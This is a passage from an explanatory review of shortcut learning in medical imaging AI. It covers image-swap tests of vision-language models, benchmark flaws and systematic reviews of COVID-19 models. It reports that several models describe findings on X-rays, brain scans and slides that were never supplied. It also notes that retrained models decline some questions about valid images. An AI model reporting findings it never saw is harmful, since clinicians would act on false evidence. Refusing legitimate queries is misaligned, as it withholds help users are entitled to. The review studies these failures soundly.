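A model that scores well without the image may still use the image when it has one. A doctor could also guess a pneumothorax from the history in the invented question, then change the answer after seeing the X-ray. Researchers can test whether a model uses the image by changing the image and keeping the text the same.

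Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83% on the original questions and 52% on the altered ones. The researchers took the drop as a sign that models depend on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledged that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

The same figures show that GPT-5 used the images. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a question can be right on only one of them, so its two scores cannot add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed its answer correctly on at least 35% of the questions. GPT-4o's scores, 37% and 42%, add up to less than 100%, so they don't show whether it used the images.

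In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) added an important control. They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present, and then swapped in another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same in some swaps and reversed in others. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would change its answer exactly when the correct answer changed.

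| System | Correct answers changed, same right answer | Correct answers changed, opposite right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med said yes to every question it answered, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small changed some of its answers, but about equally often in both swaps, so the changes had little to do with the disease. Without the first swap, the changes might have looked like evidence that Mistral-Small was reading the X-rays. Gemma and Qwen used the images, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray.

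RAD-DINO, the X-ray network in Fel's chest-drain experiment, received no text and still left about 40% of its answers unchanged, so some of the systems' failures must come from misreading X-rays rather than from the text. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 10% when they covered an area of the same size in a matching place. For RAD-DINO, the figures were 6% and 3%. Signs of disease outside the marked area could explain some of the unchanged answers, but so could the traces of equipment and positioning that misled earlier classifiers. Relying on those traces would be a shortcut within the image, which the swap test can't detect.

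The audit covered only open-weight models. Nobody seems to have run the same two swaps on GPT-5.6 Sol or other leading commercial models.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

In the withheld-image tests, the model had to choose an option, so guessing was reasonable. Asadi and colleagues also asked open questions about missing images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. Their question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, and they used GPT-5 to judge this.

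The models the researchers tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When they added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%.

Some of the responses were detailed. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a non-existent chest X-ray and found nothing wrong. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on the left side of a non-existent brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a non-existent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed features that supposedly supported its answer.

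In a separate test, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model named diseases much more often than it reported normal results or declined to diagnose, and heart attack and melanoma were among the common answers. The prompt falsely stated that it came with one attachment, so the test is most relevant to software that loses an image but still tells the model one is attached. In ordinary chat apps, the models noticed missing images more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

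Small changes in wording can determine whether a model diagnoses a missing image. *Hearsay* (2026) tested three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude. When the prompt referred to a missing picture of a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time, but when it referred to a "skin lesion", Claude always refused. The diagnoses also varied with the patient's demographic details. In the group where they varied most, 66% of Claude's made-up diagnoses came with a written admission that there was no image. A person would notice this admission, but it would be lost if a program copied only the diagnosis into a record.

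A model's confidence is also a poor warning that it isn't using the image. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models assigned their chosen answer an average probability of about 0.79 when they had no image or a black one, and 0.90 when they had a random medical image unrelated to the question.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that retraining ten models cut their rates of mirage answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The retrained models no longer described blank images. Most of their remaining errors involved a scan of the right kind from the wrong case. They also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

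### Telling a flawed benchmark from a flawed model

A benchmark that claims to measure how well models read images is flawed if the answers are available elsewhere. A model is flawed if it ignores an image that should change its answer, or if it reports findings from an image it doesn't have. The same low-quality question can expose both problems, but demonstrating each one requires a different experiment.

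| Result | Flaw in the benchmark? | Flaw in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores well without images | Yes | Not on this evidence |
| Replacing the wrong options lowers the score without images | Yes, the options gave clues | Not on this evidence |
| The answer stays the same when a new image calls for another | No | Yes, but it may have misread the image |
| The model describes a missing image | No | Yes |

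Lotfinia's audit found flaws in both the questions and the models. In 452 of its 2,548 questions, the finding was always present, so answering yes every time would score 100%. MedGemma-27B-text, which receives no image, scored 92% on these questions and beat Gemma-4-26B. This result is purely the fault of the questions. On questions that needed the X-ray, Gemma did better than the text-only model, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 63% compared with 53%. LLaVA-Med always answered yes, which is a fault of the model that a better benchmark would not fix.

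To repair benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues ran three models without images and deleted every question that any of them answered correctly. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 62% to 15%.

That fall overstates the flaw because the method deletes many good questions by chance. Three models guessing independently at random among five options would produce at least one correct answer on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The method also keeps questions whose wording misled all three models, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part.

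A better fix is to use each question at least twice, with images that require opposite answers. The text alone then gives no clue to the answer. *PathoJev* includes a test of this kind, in which the same statement is true of one patient and false of another. A text-only control had an AUC of 0.51, close to chance, as expected, while both versions of the system reached 0.73 with the images.

### When it is reasonable to rely on the text

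Doctors use a patient's history when they read a scan. The radiologist in Milan knew the emergency patients' symptoms, and a doctor given a history like the one in the invented question is right to suspect a pneumothorax before seeing an X-ray. Asadi told Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre When Asked to Diagnose*, that models can combine patterns in a question with general statistics on how common diseases are. Doctors do much the same when they estimate the probability of a disease before a test.

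Some tasks also depend little on the image. *IMCBench* (2026) scored the safety of models' advice in simulated conversations with patients from 1 to 5. Removing the image lowered the score by 0.18 on average. The drop was 0.29 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 0.17 drop for GPT-5.2 could have been due to chance. A model asked to recommend sensible next steps is supposed to use medical knowledge and the patient's history.

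A model can reasonably suggest a diagnosis from the patient's history, but it shouldn't report a finding it did not see. It could write, "The history suggests a pneumothorax, but there is no X-ray attached." If it writes "The X-ray shows a pneumothorax on the right" when there is no X-ray, that statement is false even if the patient turns out to have a pneumothorax. Reporting a finding is also unjustified when an image is attached but the model didn't use it. This is harder to catch because, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out, the response alone doesn't reveal whether the model used the image.

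The difference matters because a doctor who asks for an X-ray reading wants evidence beyond the patient's history. If the model repeats the history as a finding, the doctor will count the same evidence twice, as in the earlier example of the patient over 65. If a shortcut is defined by the evidence a model relies on, the answer is a shortcut even when it is correct.

Benchmarks that count refusals as errors wrongly reward models for answering when the image is missing. On Gu's 175 questions without images, GPT-4o scored 3%, partly because of its refusals, while GPT-5 answered and scored 38%. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on science questions. When the questions were given without their images, only 9% of responses pointed out that necessary visual evidence was missing. A fairer test would give credit for noticing the missing image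 and count any description of it as an error, even if the final answer was right.

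## How shortcuts can harm patients, and what evidence there is

A shortcut can harm a patient only if someone acts on the model's output. A doctor might send an infected patient home because the model found no disease, or treat the wrong illness because the model reported it. The risk arises when a hospital uses a model on images unlike those it was trained on, when the model is wrong about the patients who most need it, or when it repeats what the doctor already knows. The evidence that shortcuts distort models' test results is much stronger than the evidence that they have injured anyone.

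### Failure at a new hospital

DeGrave told the Allen School that when a model fails at a new hospital, it can point doctors toward the wrong diagnosis and improper treatment.

Hospital staff would easily notice a complete failure. If every X-ray at a hospital had the lettering style that a model associated with COVID-19, the model would flag every patient, and staff would soon stop trusting it.

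A partial failure is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 are infected, and its model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The model finds 90 infected patients and wrongly flags 90 uninfected ones. Then the hospital replaces some of its machines, which changes the lettering on the X-rays, and the model's sensitivity falls to 60%. It now misses 40 infected patients a month instead of 10. Positive results fall only from 180 to 150, which the staff could mistake for a drop in infections. To discover the problem, they would have to compare the model's results with laboratory tests, including tests of patients the model had cleared.

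A model's probabilities can also become misleading while its AUC stays the same. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, warn that models often lose their calibration in a new country or healthcare system and may need updating before doctors can use them safely. Of the 75 image-based COVID-19 models in their review, only one had a calibration plot. Shortcuts can cause poor calibration, but so can a difference in infection rates.

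### Failure on the patients who need help

A model can also fail at the hospital that supplied its training data. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains may miss untreated patients, and a sepsis score that rises after doctors order antibiotics comes too late to warn them.

COVID-19 classifiers could have had a similar weakness. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* (Laino, Ammirabile and colleagues, 2021) reports that the World Health Organization recommended chest imaging for diagnosis when PCR tests were unavailable or slow, or when a patient's first test was negative but doctors still strongly suspected COVID-19.

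In that last situation, a useful model would detect infections that the swab missed. But a model could do well on most infected patients and still fail on those the swab missed. Suppose a hospital moves patients to a COVID-19 ward after a positive swab and X-rays them there. A classifier that recognises images from that ward's X-ray machine would flag the patients with positive swabs but miss infected patients with negative swabs, who are on other wards.

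The usual labels would hide this failure, because datasets based on PCR results label infected patients who never test positive as uninfected. When the ward classifier clears such a patient, its answer counts as correct, while the answer of a classifier that detects the disease in the lungs counts as a false alarm.

### False confirmation

A model that repeats what the doctor already knows can do harm even when its published accuracy is correct. Suppose a doctor takes a 70-year-old patient's age into account and estimates the risk of infection at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A model with a published sensitivity and specificity of 90% then gives a positive result.

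A positive result from such a test should be nine times as common among infected patients (90%) as among uninfected ones (10%). The doctor therefore multiplies the odds of infection by nine, which gives 9 to 4, or a risk of 69%.

But if the model only estimates age and flags everyone over 60, every 70-year-old gets a positive result. The result therefore adds no information, and the estimated risk should have stayed at 20%. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 patients like this one.

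| | Positive results among 200 infected patients | Positive results among 800 uninfected patients | Share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the doctor expects | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| What the model does | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The published accuracy could still be genuine. A model that classified patients as infected based only on whether they were over 60 would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in any study where 90% of the infected patients were over 60 and 90% of the uninfected patients were not.

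Some real studies had an even sharper divide. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2021), a review of COVID-19 imaging models, found that 16 of 62 papers took their images of uninfected patients from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five.

False confirmation can also make a doctor underestimate risk. Suppose the doctor puts a 30-year-old's risk at 5% and the same model gives a negative result. The doctor divides the odds of 1 to 19 by nine and gets a risk of about 0.6%, although the actual risk is still 5%. Among 1,000 such patients, the doctor would expect about 6 infections, but there would be 50.

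A second model might make matters worse if it had learned the same shortcut. If it also flagged the 70-year-old, a doctor who treated the two results as independent would raise their estimate of the risk from 69% to 95%. This is a realistic danger because 32 of the 62 papers in the review used public datasets, so different groups could use the same data.

The doctor's mistake is larger when the model's reported accuracy is higher. Laino and colleagues cite X-ray models with sensitivities of 97.9% to 100% and specificities of 95% to 98.8%. Even with the lowest of these figures, a positive result would raise a 20% risk to 83%. The same calculation for the experienced radiologist in Milan gives 51%.

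Doctors could avoid this error if they knew how well a model worked among patients of similar age. If its sensitivity in people over 60 were 60% and its specificity 70%, a positive result would be twice as common among infected patients as among uninfected ones, and would raise the 70-year-old's risk from 20% to 33%, not 69%.

### Whether doctors catch the model's mistakes

Doctors can overrule a model, so its error rate doesn't measure how often it harms patients. The effect on patients depends partly on whether the doctor and the model make the same mistakes.

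Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and doctors working alone find it in 800 of them. Two models each find 700. The first uses the images, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'. The second relies on traces of the doctors' suspicion, so all 700 patients it finds are among the 800 the doctors had already found.

Suppose also that doctors change their minds 50% of the time when the model flags a patient whose disease they missed, and 10% of the time when it clears a patient whose disease they found.

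| | Model that reads the images | Model that relies on doctors' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model finds after doctors missed them | 140 | 0 |
| Patients the model clears after doctors found them | 240 | 100 |
| Patients correctly diagnosed in the end | 846 | 790 |

The first model helps doctors find 46 more patients than they would alone, and the second causes them to miss 10 more. Both models would have a sensitivity of 70% in an ordinary test.

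The second model's alarms would also give doctors little reason to recheck a diagnosis, because they always agree with the doctors and so seem to confirm it. A disagreement might lead someone to look at the X-ray again.

Adebayo's experiment, in which people recommended a flawed model, is only indirect evidence of what doctors would do, because the model classified dogs and the participants were not diagnosing patients.

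### What the reviews of COVID-19 models found

Two large reviews assessed the COVID-19 models with PROBAST, a tool for judging studies of medical prediction. It covers how researchers chose patients, what information the model uses, how researchers determined the outcome, and how they did the statistical analysis. A high risk of bias means the model would probably do worse in practice than its developers reported.

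*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* covered papers that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020 on models based on chest X-rays or CT scans. The search found 2,212 papers. After the reviewers removed duplicates and papers that did not qualify, 320 remained. Of these, 258 failed a quality check, which left 62.

The quality check excluded 215 papers on deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), mostly because they were poorly documented. Of these, 132 did not adequately explain how the researchers had chosen the final model, 125 how they had prepared the images, and 105 how they had trained the network. About half failed at least three of the mandatory criteria. The papers lacked details that other researchers would need to judge the models, so failing the check does not show that a model was bad.

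The 62 remaining papers also had serious problems, and the reviewers concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use. Forty-eight papers reported only internal tests. Thirteen reported external tests, but in one of these the researchers had not realised that the "external" collection included images they had used for training.

The choice of patients created a high risk of bias in 45 of the 62 papers. One reason was that anybody could contribute images to some of the public collections, so researchers could not be sure that patients labelled "COVID-19" had the disease. Another was that infected and uninfected patients often differed greatly in age or other characteristics.

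Wynants and colleagues ran a living review, which they updated as new studies appeared. The third update, completed in January 2021, was the last to assess diagnostic models. It covered 232 models of all kinds, including the 75 that used images. Among those 75:

- 55 came from studies with an inappropriate or unclear way of collecting data
- for 39, it was unclear whether the uninfected patients were people whom doctors had suspected of having COVID-19
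- for 18, the researchers often had not defined the diagnosis or had not determined it in the same way for every patient.

The second problem matters because a hospital would use the model on people with suspected COVID-19. Many of those without it have other lung diseases or similar symptoms. A study that compares infected patients with healthy people, or with X-rays taken years earlier, gives a model an easier task and more shortcuts.

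For the final version of their review, completed in 2022, Wynants and colleagues assessed only prognostic models, which mainly predict how ill an infected patient will become. They dropped diagnostic models because testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020.

| Review | What it assessed | High risk of bias | Unclear risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* | 62 papers on imaging models | 55 | 7 | 0 |
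| Wynants and colleagues, third update | 232 models of all kinds | 226 | 6 | 0 |
| Wynants and colleagues, final version | 606 prognostic models and external tests of them | 545 | 32 | 29 |

The rows are not independent, because the last two come from the same review and share many of the prognostic models.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls shortcut learning a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models. The audit by DeGrave and his co-authors makes this plausible, but the two reviews cannot show how much shortcuts contributed, because the reviewers assessed papers and did not test the models. Many of the faults they found have little to do with shortcuts. For example, half of the models in the third update were built on datasets of 338 or fewer patients, so overfitting was a serious risk.

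Wynants and colleagues singled out one diagnostic model as promising, and it was not one of the 75 image-based models. Jehi and colleagues developed it using data from 11,672 American patients with suspected COVID-19, 818 of whom had the disease. They then tested it on 2,295 later patients from other centres, and it had an AUC of 0.84. The reported AUCs of some image-based models were above 0.99, but 0.84 is more believable because Jehi and colleagues studied the kind of patients doctors would need the model for. Even so, the reviewers advised against using it until other researchers had tested it.

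### Whether hospitals used the COVID-19 models

The Allen School reported evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it to care for patients or only for research. DeGrave said complete information about the models' use was unavailable, but that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and he thought hospitals would be wary of the legal liability of relying on a relatively untested system.

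Five years later, Gensheimer (2026), a cancer doctor at Stanford, came to a similar view in *Creating strong predictive models in oncology*. He searched for deep-learning models that predicted COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found more than 1,000 papers. As far as he knew, no hospital had ended up using any of the models for patients. He argued that there was little need for them, because nasal swabs gave accurate results quickly.

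DeGrave and Gensheimer were giving informed impressions, not survey results. Wynants and colleagues found that doctors were using some COVID-19 prediction models that had no scientific publication, so the review left those models out. Developers had released 72 of the 208 new models in the review's third update as tools such as web calculators and scoring charts. Doctors could have used these tools, but the count doesn't show whether they did, and it includes models that did not use images.

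Low use in well-equipped hospitals may also not predict use elsewhere. The university team told GeekWire that trustworthy AI could support diagnosis in areas with few resources. A clinic without laboratory tests would have the most reason to try an X-ray model and the most difficulty noticing the model's mistakes.

### Whether shortcuts have injured patients

None of the COVID-19 studies and reviews described above traces an injury to a shortcut. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes the review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* in its entry on COVID-19 models. But the review's abstract describes flawed models and doesn't mention any injured patients.

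These studies are weak evidence that shortcuts have been harmless, because the researchers were not looking for injuries. DeGrave and his co-authors tested their own models on stored X-rays, and the reviewers assessed published papers. The research on Epic's sepsis model measured how accurate its scores were, not whether they harmed anyone.

Proving that a shortcut caused an injury would be difficult. Suppose an emergency doctor sends home a patient with a collapsed lung after a model reports a normal X-ray. An investigator would need the original image, the hospital's version of the model, and a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the result. The investigator could then add a chest drain to the image. If the model then reported a collapsed lung, and similar edits elsewhere in the image didn't have that effect, the missing drain would probably explain the model's error. But the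 doctor might have missed the collapsed lung even without the model.

Researchers could compare large groups of patients instead of explaining each case, but they would need a lot of data. Suppose doctors miss 10% of collapsed lungs without a model and 12% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,800 patients with a collapsed lung in each group. A hospital could therefore use a harmful model for years without seeing enough cases to detect the harm.

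### Evidence to require before using a model

Gensheimer argues that a useful prediction model must reliably improve on the alternatives, and that doctors or hospitals must be able to do something helpful with the result. A model that only repeats what the doctor already knows fails the first requirement. Its developers would not notice this from the AUC alone. They should compare the model with the doctor's own estimate, based on the patient's age, symptoms and history.

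Even an accurate prediction may not help patients. Gensheimer's example is a type of throat cancer whose outlook is much better when human papillomavirus (HPV) is present. Doctors have looked for gentler treatments for patients with HPV-positive tumours for more than 15 years, but in several prominent trials the gentler treatments controlled the cancer less well. Although HPV status predicts survival, patients with and without the virus still receive the same standard treatment. Similarly, removing every shortcut from a diagnostic model would make its results more trustworthy but would not show that they improve care.

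Wynants and colleagues recommend that developers choose a setting where doctors need the prediction, such as an emergency department. They should then collect data there, preferably from every eligible patient in turn, and describe how ill the patients were and when in the illness the model made its prediction. With that information, a hospital could see, for instance, that a pneumothorax model's test patients had already received chest drains.

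In GeekWire, the university team advised medical providers to review the studies of an AI device before fully trusting it, and to stay sceptical until well-designed clinical trials show clear medical benefits. Such a trial would reveal harm from a shortcut only if it included enough patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax. Researchers should also record each doctor's diagnosis before and after the doctor sees the model's result, to show how often doctors correct its mistakes and how often they adopt them.
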